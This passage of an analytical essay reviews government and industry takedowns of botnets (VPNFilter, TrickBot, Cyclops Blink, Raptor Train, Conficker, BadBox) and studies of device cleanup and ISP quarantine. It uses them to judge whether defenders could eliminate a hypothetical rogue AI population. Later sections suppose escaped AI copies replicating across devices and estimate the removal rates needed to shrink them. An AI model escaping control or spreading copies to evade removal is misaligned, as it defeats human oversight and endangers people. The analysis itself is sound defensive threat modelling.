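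What defenders do may matter as much as how much they spend. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of action, including prominent court cases and sentences, taken against "booter" services, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks to almost anyone for a small fee. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation reports that the study found a strong association between targeted messaging campaigns and a sharper, longer-lasting fall in attacks. This is encouraging because messages cost little, but a warning that deters a casual customer may not deter a professional botnet operator who lives where nobody will arrest him.

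Some governments have reached the opposite conclusion to Anderson and colleagues. Bartoli's *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime* describes how the European Union first relied on criminal law, found it insufficient and moved towards regulation meant to prevent attacks. Anderson and colleagues could reply that criminal law has failed because hardly anyone paid for its enforcement. The disappointing results so far are compatible with both views.

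Clayton expects cybercrime to start falling only in the long term, after politicians allow police to operate across borders, which suggests that money alone won't be enough. He thinks governments could do much more, but he wants them to grant legal authority that no single country can create by itself.

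## Botnets that governments treated as national-security threats

Governments sometimes treat a botnet as a national-security threat and use powers against it that they rarely use against ordinary criminals. Since 2018, the US military has attacked one botnet from the inside, and US courts have let the FBI delete malware from computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. If low priority is the main reason botnets survive, these botnets should have fared much worse than others.

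### VPNFilter

In May 2018, the FBI acted against VPNFilter, a botnet of home and office routers and storage devices. The equipment maker Cisco estimated that VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 devices in at least 54 countries, SecurityWeek reported. US intelligence had linked the botnet's operators to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The malware's first stage gave the operators a foothold and fetched a second stage, which could spy or do damage. Restarting a router removed only the second stage, so the first could fetch it again. According to the security company Trend Micro, the first stage downloaded a photograph from an image-hosting site and calculated a server's address from the GPS coordinates stored in the file. If the photograph was missing, it tried a domain that the operators controlled. If that failed too, it waited for the operators to send it an address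 directly.

Court orders allowed the FBI to seize the domain. Infected devices that looked for the photograph there now reached an FBI server, which recorded their internet addresses. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that tracks infected devices, passed the addresses to internet providers and national response teams. The FBI also asked owners to restart their devices, which would temporarily remove the second stage and make the first stage contact the server, revealing the infection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* called this a first step. Officials wanted to find as many infected devices as possible before the operators noticed the weakness.

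Two months later, on 24 July, the number of addresses contacting the seized domain peaked at 14,966, according to Shadowserver (2022). The other 485,000 devices may still have been infected, because the FBI's server could count only devices that looked for the domain, and some internet services blocked the domain. Only new firmware (the software built into a device) could fix an infected router completely. In *VPNFilter*, Shadowserver thought many poorly managed routers were unlikely to get it.

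More than two years after the seizure, Trend Micro and Shadowserver still found 5,447 devices contacting the domain in a single day. They imitated the operators by sending these devices an address directly, and 363 connected to it. Anyone who understood the malware could have taken over those 363. Trend Micro expected the infections to last until people physically replaced the devices. Many owners couldn't have updated their routers because their internet provider had supplied them and kept the login.

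The analysis dates from January 2021, so the count had fallen by 64 percent in about 30 months. In the earlier model, that is a removal rate of roughly 0.1 percent per day, which halves a population in about 20 months. Removal this slow reduced the count only because few new infections were replacing the old ones.

The operation against VPNFilter worked in that the botnet was essentially offline by the time of Trend Micro's analysis. But its apparent successor, Cyclops Blink, was infecting devices by June 2019, about a year after the FBI seized VPNFilter's domain.

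### TrickBot

TrickBot belonged to Russian-speaking criminals. It had infected over a million devices since 2016, according to a Microsoft figure reported by CyberScoop. Criminals used it to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Before the US presidential election of November 2020, officials and companies feared that someone would use it to lock election systems.

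In late September, someone with inside access to the TrickBot botnet twice sent every infected computer a command to disconnect from the operators' servers. The intruder also added millions of fake victims to the operators' database. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, first reported this, and the *Washington Post* then reported that the intruder was US Cyber Command, part of the military. Lawfare notes that Cyber Command had acted against non-state groups before, but its earlier targets included the Islamic State. This was unusually high priority for a criminal botnet. Even so, the officials who spoke to the *Post* wanted to distract TrickBot's operators "for at least a while" and didn't expect to destroy the botnet.

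In a separate campaign, Microsoft obtained an order from the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia to halt TrickBot's operations, according to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020). It then identified 69 servers and disabled 62 of them. The other seven were hijacked household or office devices that the operators were using as servers. The operators tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that they had disabled 120 of the 128 servers by 18 October.

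This is good evidence that priority can speed up the removal of command servers. Kepner and colleagues say that botnet takedowns usually take months to years. But Microsoft found a new TrickBot server, settled the legal method and shut the server down in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. Speed like this needs preparation, though, and Microsoft's investigators had spent years mapping TrickBot's servers. They also had to keep returning to court for new orders.

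Within about a week, TrickBot's operators tried to bring almost as many servers online as they had lost. If Microsoft had stopped after taking down 62 servers, the botnet could have been back near its original size before the election.

Observers disagreed about how much the two campaigns achieved in the first month. On 10 October, Alex Holden of Hold Security told KrebsOnSecurity that TrickBot's ransomware business was "pretty much back in full swing". The operators still had passwords and other data from more than 2.7 million systems, and some were discussing raising their ransom demands to recover their losses. But Holden spoke before Microsoft announced its campaign. Ten days later, Microsoft believed the operators were spending most of their effort on rebuilding and had asked a rival gang to help spread their malware. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber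 Command disruption* also reported encouraging signs after some initial doubts.

TrickBot recovered over the following year. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims after the takedown. In November 2021, TrickBot helped revive Emotet, another botnet, according to CyberScoop's *Emotet’s comeback is getting a boost from fellow botnet TrickBot*. IBM's *Trickbot rising* notes that the gang had also recovered from the arrest of one of its developers.

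The takedown may still have slowed TrickBot. A million infections in four years is about 250,000 a year, well above Check Point's figure for roughly the year after the takedown. But Microsoft and Check Point monitor different computers, so this comparison is weak evidence.

TrickBot's operators eventually shut it down on 24 February 2022, 16 months after Microsoft's campaign. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* (2022) had found no new campaigns between 28 December 2021 and 17 February 2022, and concluded that the operators were moving to other malware. According to The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022), the Conti ransomware gang had recruited several of TrickBot's leading members, and security software had become good at recognising the old program. Defenders can take some credit for the improved detection, but the botnet ended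 because its operators had better options, and they remained in business.

### How defenders delete malware remotely

A takedown doesn't clean the infected devices, so US courts have begun to let law enforcement remove malware from them without first asking their owners. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, calls one such order unprecedented. The order let law enforcement enter victims' computers to delete malware left by Hafnium, a China-linked group that had broken into tens of thousands of machines.

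The procedure generally goes like this:

1. Investigators study a copy of the malware to learn which commands it accepts and where it expects them to come from.
2. They test a command that deletes or disables it, and check that the command doesn't damage the device or collect its owner's data.
3. Prosecutors ask a judge for a warrant to send the command to infected devices.
4. The FBI sends the command, either through servers it has taken from the operator or by contacting the malware directly.
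5. In some cases the FBI also changes the device's settings to keep the operator out, for instance by blocking connections to command servers.
6. The FBI notifies the owners, often through their internet providers, because it may know nothing about them except an internet address.

One such operation removed PlugX, malware used by Chinese-backed hackers. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

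Deleting the malware usually leaves the flaw that let it in. Suppose a router has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet install software on it. The FBI deletes the malware and adds a rule that blocks the operator, but the router keeps this rule only in its temporary memory. If a power cut restarts the router, the rule is lost, and the operator's scanning software can find the router and infect it again. A patch from the manufacturer would prevent this, but somebody has to install it, and manufacturers stop writing patches for old models.

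### Cyclops Blink

Cyclops Blink, the GRU's replacement for VPNFilter, infected devices made by WatchGuard and ASUS, mostly firewalls, which control traffic into a network. It installed itself as a fake firmware update, so restarting a device didn't remove it. On 23 February 2022, British and American security agencies issued a joint warning, and WatchGuard released tools to find and remove the malware. Shadowserver sent network owners a list of 25 command servers and 1,573 probably infected addresses in 70 countries.

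Owners had unusually good reasons to clean up their devices. Two governments had warned them about Russian military hackers, the main manufacturer had given them a cleanup tool, and the FBI was trying to contact them individually. They cleaned thousands of devices, but most of the originally infected devices remained infected in mid-March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*.

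On 18 March, a court authorised the FBI to remove the malware from the command devices, which were themselves hijacked firewalls. The FBI cleaned every command device it had identified that was still infected. It also closed the ports the GRU had used to reach them, though an owner could reopen the port by restarting the device. The FBI didn't contact the thousands of ordinary infected devices, which lost their connection to the GRU but kept the malware.

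Shadowserver's count of probably infected addresses fell to 553 by 8 April and to 511 by 21 April, about a month after the court's decision. The removal rate was roughly 2.4 percent per day up to 8 April and 0.6 percent per day after it. These rates are approximate because Shadowserver's lists may not cover exactly the same devices. The slowdown is what we would expect if attentive owners acted early and most of the rest weren't going to act.

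*Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* announced a January 2024 operation to disrupt a GRU botnet of hundreds of home and office routers. It was the third U.S. operation against a GRU botnet in under six years. The people who built these botnets could try again after each operation. During the VPNFilter operation, an FBI official had acknowledged that arrest and prosecution might not be readily available.

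### The KV botnet and Raptor Train

In two operations against botnets used by Chinese state hackers, the FBI went further and also acted on the ordinary infected devices. The KV botnet consisted of hundreds of small office and home routers in the United States. The group Volt Typhoon used them to hide its location when it broke into energy, water, transport and communications systems. Healey notes that home routers suit this purpose because they usually fall outside companies' defences.

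Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, called Volt Typhoon's activity a potential threat to Americans' physical safety "that the FBI is not going to tolerate". In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware from the routers and blocked their communication with the devices that controlled them. Nearly all the routers were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their manufacturers no longer issued updates. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, warned that restarting a router would undo the protection and that the group could exploit the cleaned routers again. Researchers later reported that the group was rebuilding the botnet.

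The only lasting fix was to replace these routers, which the FBI could only recommend. If there were 900 routers and a new one cost $150, the government could have replaced them all for $135,000. This might not have ended the botnet, because Volt Typhoon could then have looked for other outdated routers. But the government declined to spend even that much on a threat to its water supply, so it could have done more with more money.

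Raptor Train was much larger, with more than 200,000 infected routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices around the world. Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, controlled the botnet and let customers log in and use the devices. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of a US telecoms company, identified it in July 2023. In 2024, the FBI took over Integrity's servers and used them to send disabling commands to the malware. Someone tried to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's systems with traffic, but failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China State-Sponsored Hackers*.

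This case gives the strongest support to the view that priority is what matters. The FBI disrupted a global botnet while an opponent was fighting back. It succeeded because all the devices received commands from servers it could capture. Once it had the servers, 200,000 devices were not much harder to reach than 2,000 would have been. It couldn't use the same method against infected machines that no central server controlled.

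The Justice Department announced no arrests in the operation and described no step that closed the flaws in the devices. It also didn't say in its announcement how many devices ran the disabling command.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The international operation in March, mentioned earlier, was the largest of 2026. It targeted four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had over three million devices and were used mainly to overwhelm websites with traffic. Akamai, which took part, estimated Aisuru and Kimwolf at between one and four million devices. Some of the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. The botnets had also attacked addresses belonging to the US Department of Defense, whose criminal investigators led the American part of the operation.

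The investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany pursued the people running the botnets. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf, as KrebsOnSecurity reported. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. Volt Typhoon's members and the GRU's officers have much less reason to fear arrest, so in this respect the people running these botnets were easier targets.

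The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the aim as preventing further infections and "limiting or eliminating" the botnets' ability to attack. It mentions no cleanup of the three million devices, which other criminals were ready to take over. Kimwolf could infect devices hidden behind a home router. On 2 January, the security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was exploiting, which slowed its spread somewhat. But several other botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Defenders could destroy each of these botnets in turn and still face about as many infected devices, as with Hajime and Mozi earlier.

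Twenty companies and other organisations helped, including Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. The federal prosecutor's office in Alaska handled the American case, with one named prosecutor and help from the FBI's Anchorage office. These botnets got far more attention than most, but the team on the American case was small for the largest botnets of their kind in the world.

### What remained afterwards

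| Botnet | Size before the operation | What defenders removed or disabled | About one or two months later | A year or more later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPNFilter (2018) | At least 500,000 devices | One control domain | 14,966 addresses contacting the domain | 5,447 devices still contacting it; a successor botnet in use |
| TrickBot (2020) | Over 1 million devices infected since 2016 | 120 of 128 servers | Operators rebuilding | Over 140,000 further victims; operators shut it down in 2022 |
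| Cyclops Blink (2022) | Thousands of devices | Malware on all identified command devices | 511 addresses probably infected | – |
| KV botnet (2023) | Hundreds of US routers | Malware on the routers | – | Reports of rebuilding |
| Raptor Train (2024) | Over 200,000 devices | Operators' control; commands sent to disable the malware | – | – |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad (2026) | Over 3 million devices | Domains and servers | – | Less than a year has passed |

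The dashes mark missing long-term figures, which make both explanations hard to test. The Justice Department's announcements come soon after a takedown, so they can't show how many devices are later reinfected. Raptor Train may have stayed offline, which would be a success for a high-priority effort, or its operators may have quietly replaced it. VPNFilter has the best long-term figures because Shadowserver kept counting infections for years.

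### Limited aims and partial efforts

If nobody tried to eliminate a botnet, its recovery isn't evidence that it can't be eliminated. The officials behind the military attack on TrickBot expected it to recover, and Microsoft said its own campaign was meant to disrupt TrickBot during the election period. By that standard, Microsoft had reason to be satisfied. The FBI's temporary blocks on the KV routers also gave owners time to replace them, even if few did.

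Modest aims don't excuse every failure, though. Wray did not describe the KV botnet as something to suppress for a few months, and the deputy attorney general said the operation was "wiping out" the malware. Yet the FBI used a method that a power cut could partly undo. It may have wanted a permanent fix but had no lawful or safe way to impose one on privately owned routers. If so, those obstacles limited its aims, and we can't treat the two as separate explanations.

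None of these efforts combined arrests, the seizure of command servers and a thorough cleanup of infected devices. The Raptor Train operation dealt with the servers and the malware but not the company in Beijing. In 2026, police went after operators and servers but did not clean up the infected devices. Defenders repeatedly removed TrickBot's servers, while most of its operators stayed free. The earlier example of 10,000 cameras showed that whatever defenders leave in place can be enough to rebuild a botnet. These cases therefore don't show whether doing all three at once would work.

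The successes may also make defenders look more capable than they are. The FBI can send a disabling command only if it can find the malware's control system and imitate or capture it, so these successes are limited to botnets with that weakness. We expect fewer attempts against botnets that have no central servers or that reject commands from anyone but their operator. A related problem is that machines can stay infected long after defenders have cut off the operator, as happened with Conficker, a much older botnet.

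Still, the cases show that higher priority helps with some kinds of work more than others. Server shutdowns became much faster when Microsoft treated them as urgent. Arrests still depended mostly on where the operators lived. The effect on cleanup is the least clear. Warnings and tools from governments and manufacturers left many devices infected with Cyclops Blink, but no government tried to compel cleanup or paid for replacements.

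### How far these efforts fell short of an all-out campaign

Supporters of the hopeful argument imagine a government response to rogue AI much larger than any of these. Governments would presumably continue until no copies were left, act in many countries at once, and accept serious disruption to ordinary users.

The TrickBot campaigns came closest in intensity, because a military unit and one of the world's largest companies attacked the same botnet within weeks of each other. But Cyber Command's operation lasted about ten days, and Microsoft's stated plan ran only until election day. Raptor Train came closest in scale. The KV operation reached only hundreds of routers in one country. The Cyclops Blink operation did not touch ordinary infected devices, and the VPNFilter operation relied on the public to restart and update their own equipment. The March 2026 operation involved three countries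 and the most devices, but its stated aim was mainly to stop attacks.

These operations fell furthest short in how much collateral damage defenders would tolerate. The Justice Department stressed in the KV, Raptor Train and PlugX cases that its commands did not affect the legitimate functions of anyone's device. Microsoft explained that cleaning TrickBot's hijacked routers was delicate because internet providers had to keep legitimate traffic flowing. Frightened people accept much more disruption. When the SQL Slammer worm disrupted the internet in January 2003, the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off for a week to patch its systems, at a cost of millions of dollars. No botnet operation described here forced anyone to disconnect an infected device, although disconnecting it would have immediately stopped it from receiving orders.

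After these operations, people rebuilt the botnets or replaced them with new ones. A rogue AI population would have no operator to do this, so if an all-out campaign removed every copy, the population would not return unless another AI escaped or someone released one. But any copies that defenders missed would be more dangerous than the remains of VPNFilter, which did little after 2018 except wait for instructions.

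If AI copies doubled every three days, defenders would need to remove more than about 23 percent of them per day to shrink the population. The VPNFilter count fell by about 0.1 percent per day, and the Cyclops Blink count by only 2.4 percent per day even in its faster early period. Microsoft, by contrast, could shut down a new TrickBot server within three hours. Defenders would have a good chance against AI copies that depended on a small number of servers they could seize. If removal depended on the owners of individual devices, it would have to be at least ten times faster than it was for Cyclops Blink.

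## Infected machines that their owners do not clean

Many owners were slow to clean Cyclops Blink off their firewalls despite official warnings. Many owners may be unable to clean their devices, which would make leftover infections a structural limit, or they may have little reason to, which governments and internet providers could change. The best evidence comes from two studies led from Delft University of Technology, whose results seem to conflict. One found that national cleanup programmes made no visible difference to the Conficker botnet. The other found that when a provider cut infected customers off from most of the internet, nearly all of them removed the malware within two weeks.

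### How defenders cut off Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began spreading between Windows computers on 21 November 2008. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw four weeks earlier, but about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). A second version also spread through USB sticks, so one employee's stick could reinfect a company's network after the whole network had been cleaned. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, so infected computers were less likely to get the patch.

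Every day, each computer infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them, rather than relying on a command server at a fixed address. The operators could send new instructions by registering any one of these domains, so defenders had to block all 250.

The security company FireEye had already tried this kind of blocking in late 2008 against Srizbi, a large spam botnet. It registered Srizbi's domains before the operators could. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye lacked the funding to continue, and the operators regained control. Srizbi is one of the clearest cases we have of a botnet surviving because its opponents lacked money.

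Defenders put much more effort into Conficker. In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group. Members registered or blocked the domains in advance and directed many of them to a sinkhole, a set of servers that only recorded which computers tried to connect. Route Fifty (2011) reports that ICANN waived its mandatory registration fees for the first time.

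The operators then released a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, under more than 100 top-level domains such as .com and the country codes. The group had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries, and it largely succeeded. But it made small errors twice in March, and nearly a million computers received the new version. This version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. In April, the operators used these computers to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought it, for $50 to $100 each. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011. By then, the operators had lost control of most of the botnet.

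### The computers that stayed infected

A year after Conficker first appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had it. The Conficker Working Group called cleanup its biggest failure. Some members wished they had concentrated on cleanup from the start, while others doubted that cleaning every computer had ever been realistic.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measures how quickly Conficker infections went away, using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suits this purpose unusually well because its operators had given up and Microsoft had issued the patch before the worm appeared. Changes in the later years therefore mostly reflect what owners and their internet providers did.

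The records list internet addresses, not computers, which can badly distort comparisons between countries. German customers typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months, so over a week one German computer could look like seven. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. They compared 62 countries, leaving out India, where many customers shared an address, and Malaysia, where the data had long gaps. For each country they estimated how fast infections grew, how high they peaked and how fast they then declined.

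Conficker infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country. The decline was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. The median works out to a removal rate of about 0.13 percent per day, close to the 0.1 percent calculated earlier for VPNFilter. Nearly a million computers still had Conficker after six years, and DomainTools reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

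In many countries, the Conficker botnet shrank more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly ran on. If its victims had upgraded as often as everyone else, the botnet would have shrunk faster, even if none of them had removed the infection. Many of the remaining computers seem to have belonged to people who neither maintained nor replaced them.

### Infections without an operator

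These leftover computers did very little harm as a botnet, because nobody could send them commands. Infected computers are a surviving botnet only if somebody can still use them, so the leftover infections don't mean the takedown failed. It achieved the working group's main aim of stopping the operators from doing serious damage.

These machines stay harmless only while defenders control the botnet's domains, though. The Conficker group had to keep blocking domains for years, and Srizbi's operators regained control of their botnet after defenders could no longer afford to register its domains. Computers that nobody cleans are also easy targets for other criminals. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet. Of the GameoverZeus addresses, 15 percent also appeared in Conficker's records, or 6 percent when the records were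 compared day by day. Both figures are surprisingly high, since each botnet had infected only a small share of broadband customers.

Even so, slow cleanup is usually acceptable once defenders have seized an ordinary botnet's command servers, but not if the malware spreads and acts without instructions.

### What national programmes achieved

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes for cleaning up infected computers, and Finland had run one since 2005. Typically, a national centre collected the addresses of infected computers and passed them to internet providers, who told the affected customers. A website, and sometimes a call centre, then helped people remove the malware.

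Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these programmes slowed Conficker's growth, lowered its peak or sped up its decline. When they compared the rates of decline in countries with and without a programme, the p-value was 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

So few countries ran programmes that the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The German centre opened only in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before that. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to providers, but the providers may have ignored it because they considered the botnet dead. So we can be fairly confident that the programmes did little about Conficker, but we can't conclude that providers would have failed if they had really tried.

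The same data even provide weak evidence that they can succeed. Dutch consumer providers' networks contained 72 percent of the country's Conficker infections in 2010 but only 37 percent in 2013. For every 100 infections elsewhere in the Netherlands, these networks went from about 257 to about 59. The two largest Dutch providers, KPN and Ziggo, were running their own cleanup programmes around the start of this period. This is only one country, and something else may have caused the change, but no other programme country saw a similar shift.

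The results elsewhere are harder to interpret. Germany's centre reported many visitors, many completed cleanups and a general fall in malware. But many of the visitors came to its website without being prompted by their provider, so the centre may have mostly helped people who were already willing to act. In Japan, about a third of the infected computers were outside consumer providers' networks, so a programme that works through those providers could do little about them.

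Finland has had low infection rates for years, and Asghari and colleagues credit its long effort. They may be right, but several other wealthy countries had similarly few Conficker infections without a national programme. Finland's programme also seems to have done more to keep infections low than to speed up their removal, since it was one of the programmes that had no visible effect on Conficker's decline.

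In 2012 the United States adopted a voluntary Anti-Bot Code, under which internet providers would contact and help infected customers. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that they had notified customers about Conficker under their own policies. Some customers repeatedly ignored the notices, and others cleaned their computers but were soon reinfected. Still, both providers had relatively low peak infection levels.

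Software piracy and a country's general level of technological development did matter. Together they explained 78 percent of the variation in how many vulnerable computers Conficker had infected at its peak. At similar levels of development, countries with high piracy had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable computer as countries with low piracy. Less developed countries had 2.2 times as many as more developed ones with similar piracy. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. Microsoft says it sends security updates to pirated copies too, but people who have turned updates off don't get them automatically.

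These figures explain how many computers got infected but not how fast people cleaned them. Belarus had the fastest decline of all 62 countries, although its peak was well above the median. The lesson for defenders is mainly about prevention. A few software companies can protect hundreds of millions of computers by making updates install automatically, whereas a cleanup campaign has to persuade owners one at a time.

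### Quarantine

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied a more forceful approach at a European internet provider with several million customers. When data from Shadowserver showed that a customer had a device infected with Mirai, the provider quarantined the customer's whole connection. The customer could then reach only 41 approved domains, such as those for online banking, webmail and antivirus tools. If they tried to visit any other website, they were sent to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it.

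Customers could release themselves from quarantine by filling in a form that said what they had done about the problem. Customers quarantined repeatedly within 30 days lost this option and had to ask the provider's staff to release them. The provider released customers after 30 days even if they had done nothing.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an e-mail with similar advice, or no notice for the first 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if none of their sensors detected the infection again in the following three weeks.

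| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| E-mail only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

About 3 of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected, compared with about 11 of the 43 who heard nothing. The difference is statistically significant, though the groups are small and come from one provider. The e-mails had no visible effect. The researchers later interviewed 16 of the people who had been sent only an e-mail, and half didn't remember getting it. This may partly explain why the national programmes did so little, since they relied heavily on telling people about a problem that they could ignore.

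Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. Almost a third ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. But around 40 percent disconnected a device, which works even if the owner doesn't understand why.

The cleanups also lasted longer than Çetin and colleagues expected. When they connected vulnerable devices to the internet in a laboratory, most were reinfected within an hour of a restart, and a router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average. Yet only 5 of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier reappeared in the data during the next five months. The researchers considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

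Mirai was easy to remove, however, because it disappears when the owner restarts the device. That is probably why 74 percent of the customers who heard nothing got rid of it anyway. Their average removal rate was about 10 percent per day, roughly 75 times the median rate for Conficker, which survives a restart. The malware author's design choice thus seems to have affected cleanup far more than any of the national programmes did. Çetin and colleagues expected cleanup rates to fall because malware that survives a restart had already begun to appear on cameras and similar devices.

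Quarantine increased the average removal rate to about 18 percent per day. It also stops an infected device from attacking or infecting strangers while its owner decides what to do, a benefit this figure leaves out. For a provider that uses quarantine, fast detection may therefore matter more than fast cleanup. The provider in this study detected infections poorly because it relied on Shadowserver's data, which on a typical day showed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers saw with a larger network of sensors. Better data would fix much of this problem, and a government could easily pay for it.

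### What quarantine costs

Across both parts of the study, the provider quarantined 137 customers. Of these, 65 called the help desk, 22 said they couldn't work and 6 threatened to cancel their contracts. The angriest ran small businesses on home connections. But of the 76 customers the researchers interviewed, 17 said they were satisfied with how the provider had handled the problem, and only 9 were dissatisfied or angry.

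Suppose a country quarantined 100,000 infected households and got the same results. About 47,000 would call for help, 16,000 would say they couldn't work and 4,000 would threaten to change provider. Two weeks later, 18,000 fewer households would be infected than if nobody had acted. Quarantine would help more against malware that survives a restart, because fewer infections would go away on their own, but those infections would also be harder to clean up.

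Providers already had little financial reason to act, and one that quarantines infected customers also risks losing the angriest to a competitor that does not. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, Noroozian writes that quarantine "works but is costly". Çetin and colleagues found that only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system. Even the provider they studied did not quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers legally responsible for infections on their networks. If a law required every provider to use quarantine, customers could not avoid it by switching.

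### Devices that cannot be cleaned

Quarantine gives the owner a strong reason to act, but some devices, like the outdated routers in the KV botnet, have no update to install. In Çetin and colleagues' study, about half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after two weeks, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage devices, although the difference could be due to chance. Routers may also be easier to deal with because, as Noroozian notes, many of the infected devices are the providers' own routers, which a provider could update or replace without persuading anyone that there is a problem.

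Other devices already have malware when they are sold. In 2023, researchers at the security company Human discovered BadBox, a botnet of cheap Android TV boxes, phones and tablets, and observed more than 74,000 infected devices. Help Net Security's *Millions of Android devices roped into Badbox 2.0 botnet* explains that owners can't uninstall the malware because it is in a part of the firmware that they can't change. Human and its partners disrupted BadBox, but the company warned that it was likely to return.

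Its successor, BadBox 2.0, had infected more than 10 million devices by 2025. That March, defenders cut 500,000 of them off from the command servers, according to Red Hot Cyber, but the FBI later reported that the botnet was growing again because people kept buying infected devices. Google sued the operators in July. *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (Schneier, 2025) compares the suit to an earlier one by Meta and describes a private company stepping into "a regulatory void left by governments". EFF (2025), a digital rights group that had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against resellers, found that sellers on Amazon were still offering many of the affected models. EFF also said the FBI's list of warning signs was of little use to ordinary people, who have no equipment for monitoring their home networks.

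This is the steady inflow of the earlier model, with shops supplying the new devices instead of an operator's scanning software.

Certification hasn't fully solved the problem either. In November 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google blamed the boxes' Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, which had sold criminals access to its customers' boxes. The boxes had passed Google's security tests because the malware loaded only after the buyer first switched the box on. Google has since closed this gap and banned the company. But the malware reinstalls itself if the owner removes it, and the security firm Synthient advises people to get rid of the boxes, according to Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own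 devices*.

In the same month, Human disrupted BadBox 3.0, which had generated about 40 billion fraudulent ad requests a day at its peak. Human linked it to another Chinese manufacturer, TXCZ. Mediasat's *Infected Chinese TV boxes ran the largest ad fraud scheme ever disclosed* (2026) notes that Human didn't say how many devices were infected. The boxes downloaded their malware from public websites where programmers share code, and the operators had several backups. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) explains that the operators also ran a relay, so the downloads would continue even if a provider blocked those websites. Antivirus programs detected almost none of the newer malware.

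Owners may also want to keep these boxes. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, which was listed on Walmart's and Best Buy's websites for around $400. It is advertised as providing more than 2,200 paid channels and streaming services without a subscription, and the software it requires relays strangers' internet traffic through the owner's connection. A household that throws out a Superbox, unlike one that replaces an infected camera, has to start paying for television subscriptions.

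Governments could still do a lot by paying to replace infected TV boxes. If a replacement cost $55, roughly the price of the boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, replacing 10 million would cost $550 million. That is about a twentieth of what users worldwide spend each year on cleaning up infected machines, by Anderson and colleagues' estimate. But governments would first have to stop the sale of infected boxes, or people could trade one in and buy another infected one. They would also have to find the infected boxes already in use, and BadBox 2.0 had devices in 222 countries and territories.

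### What higher priority could remove

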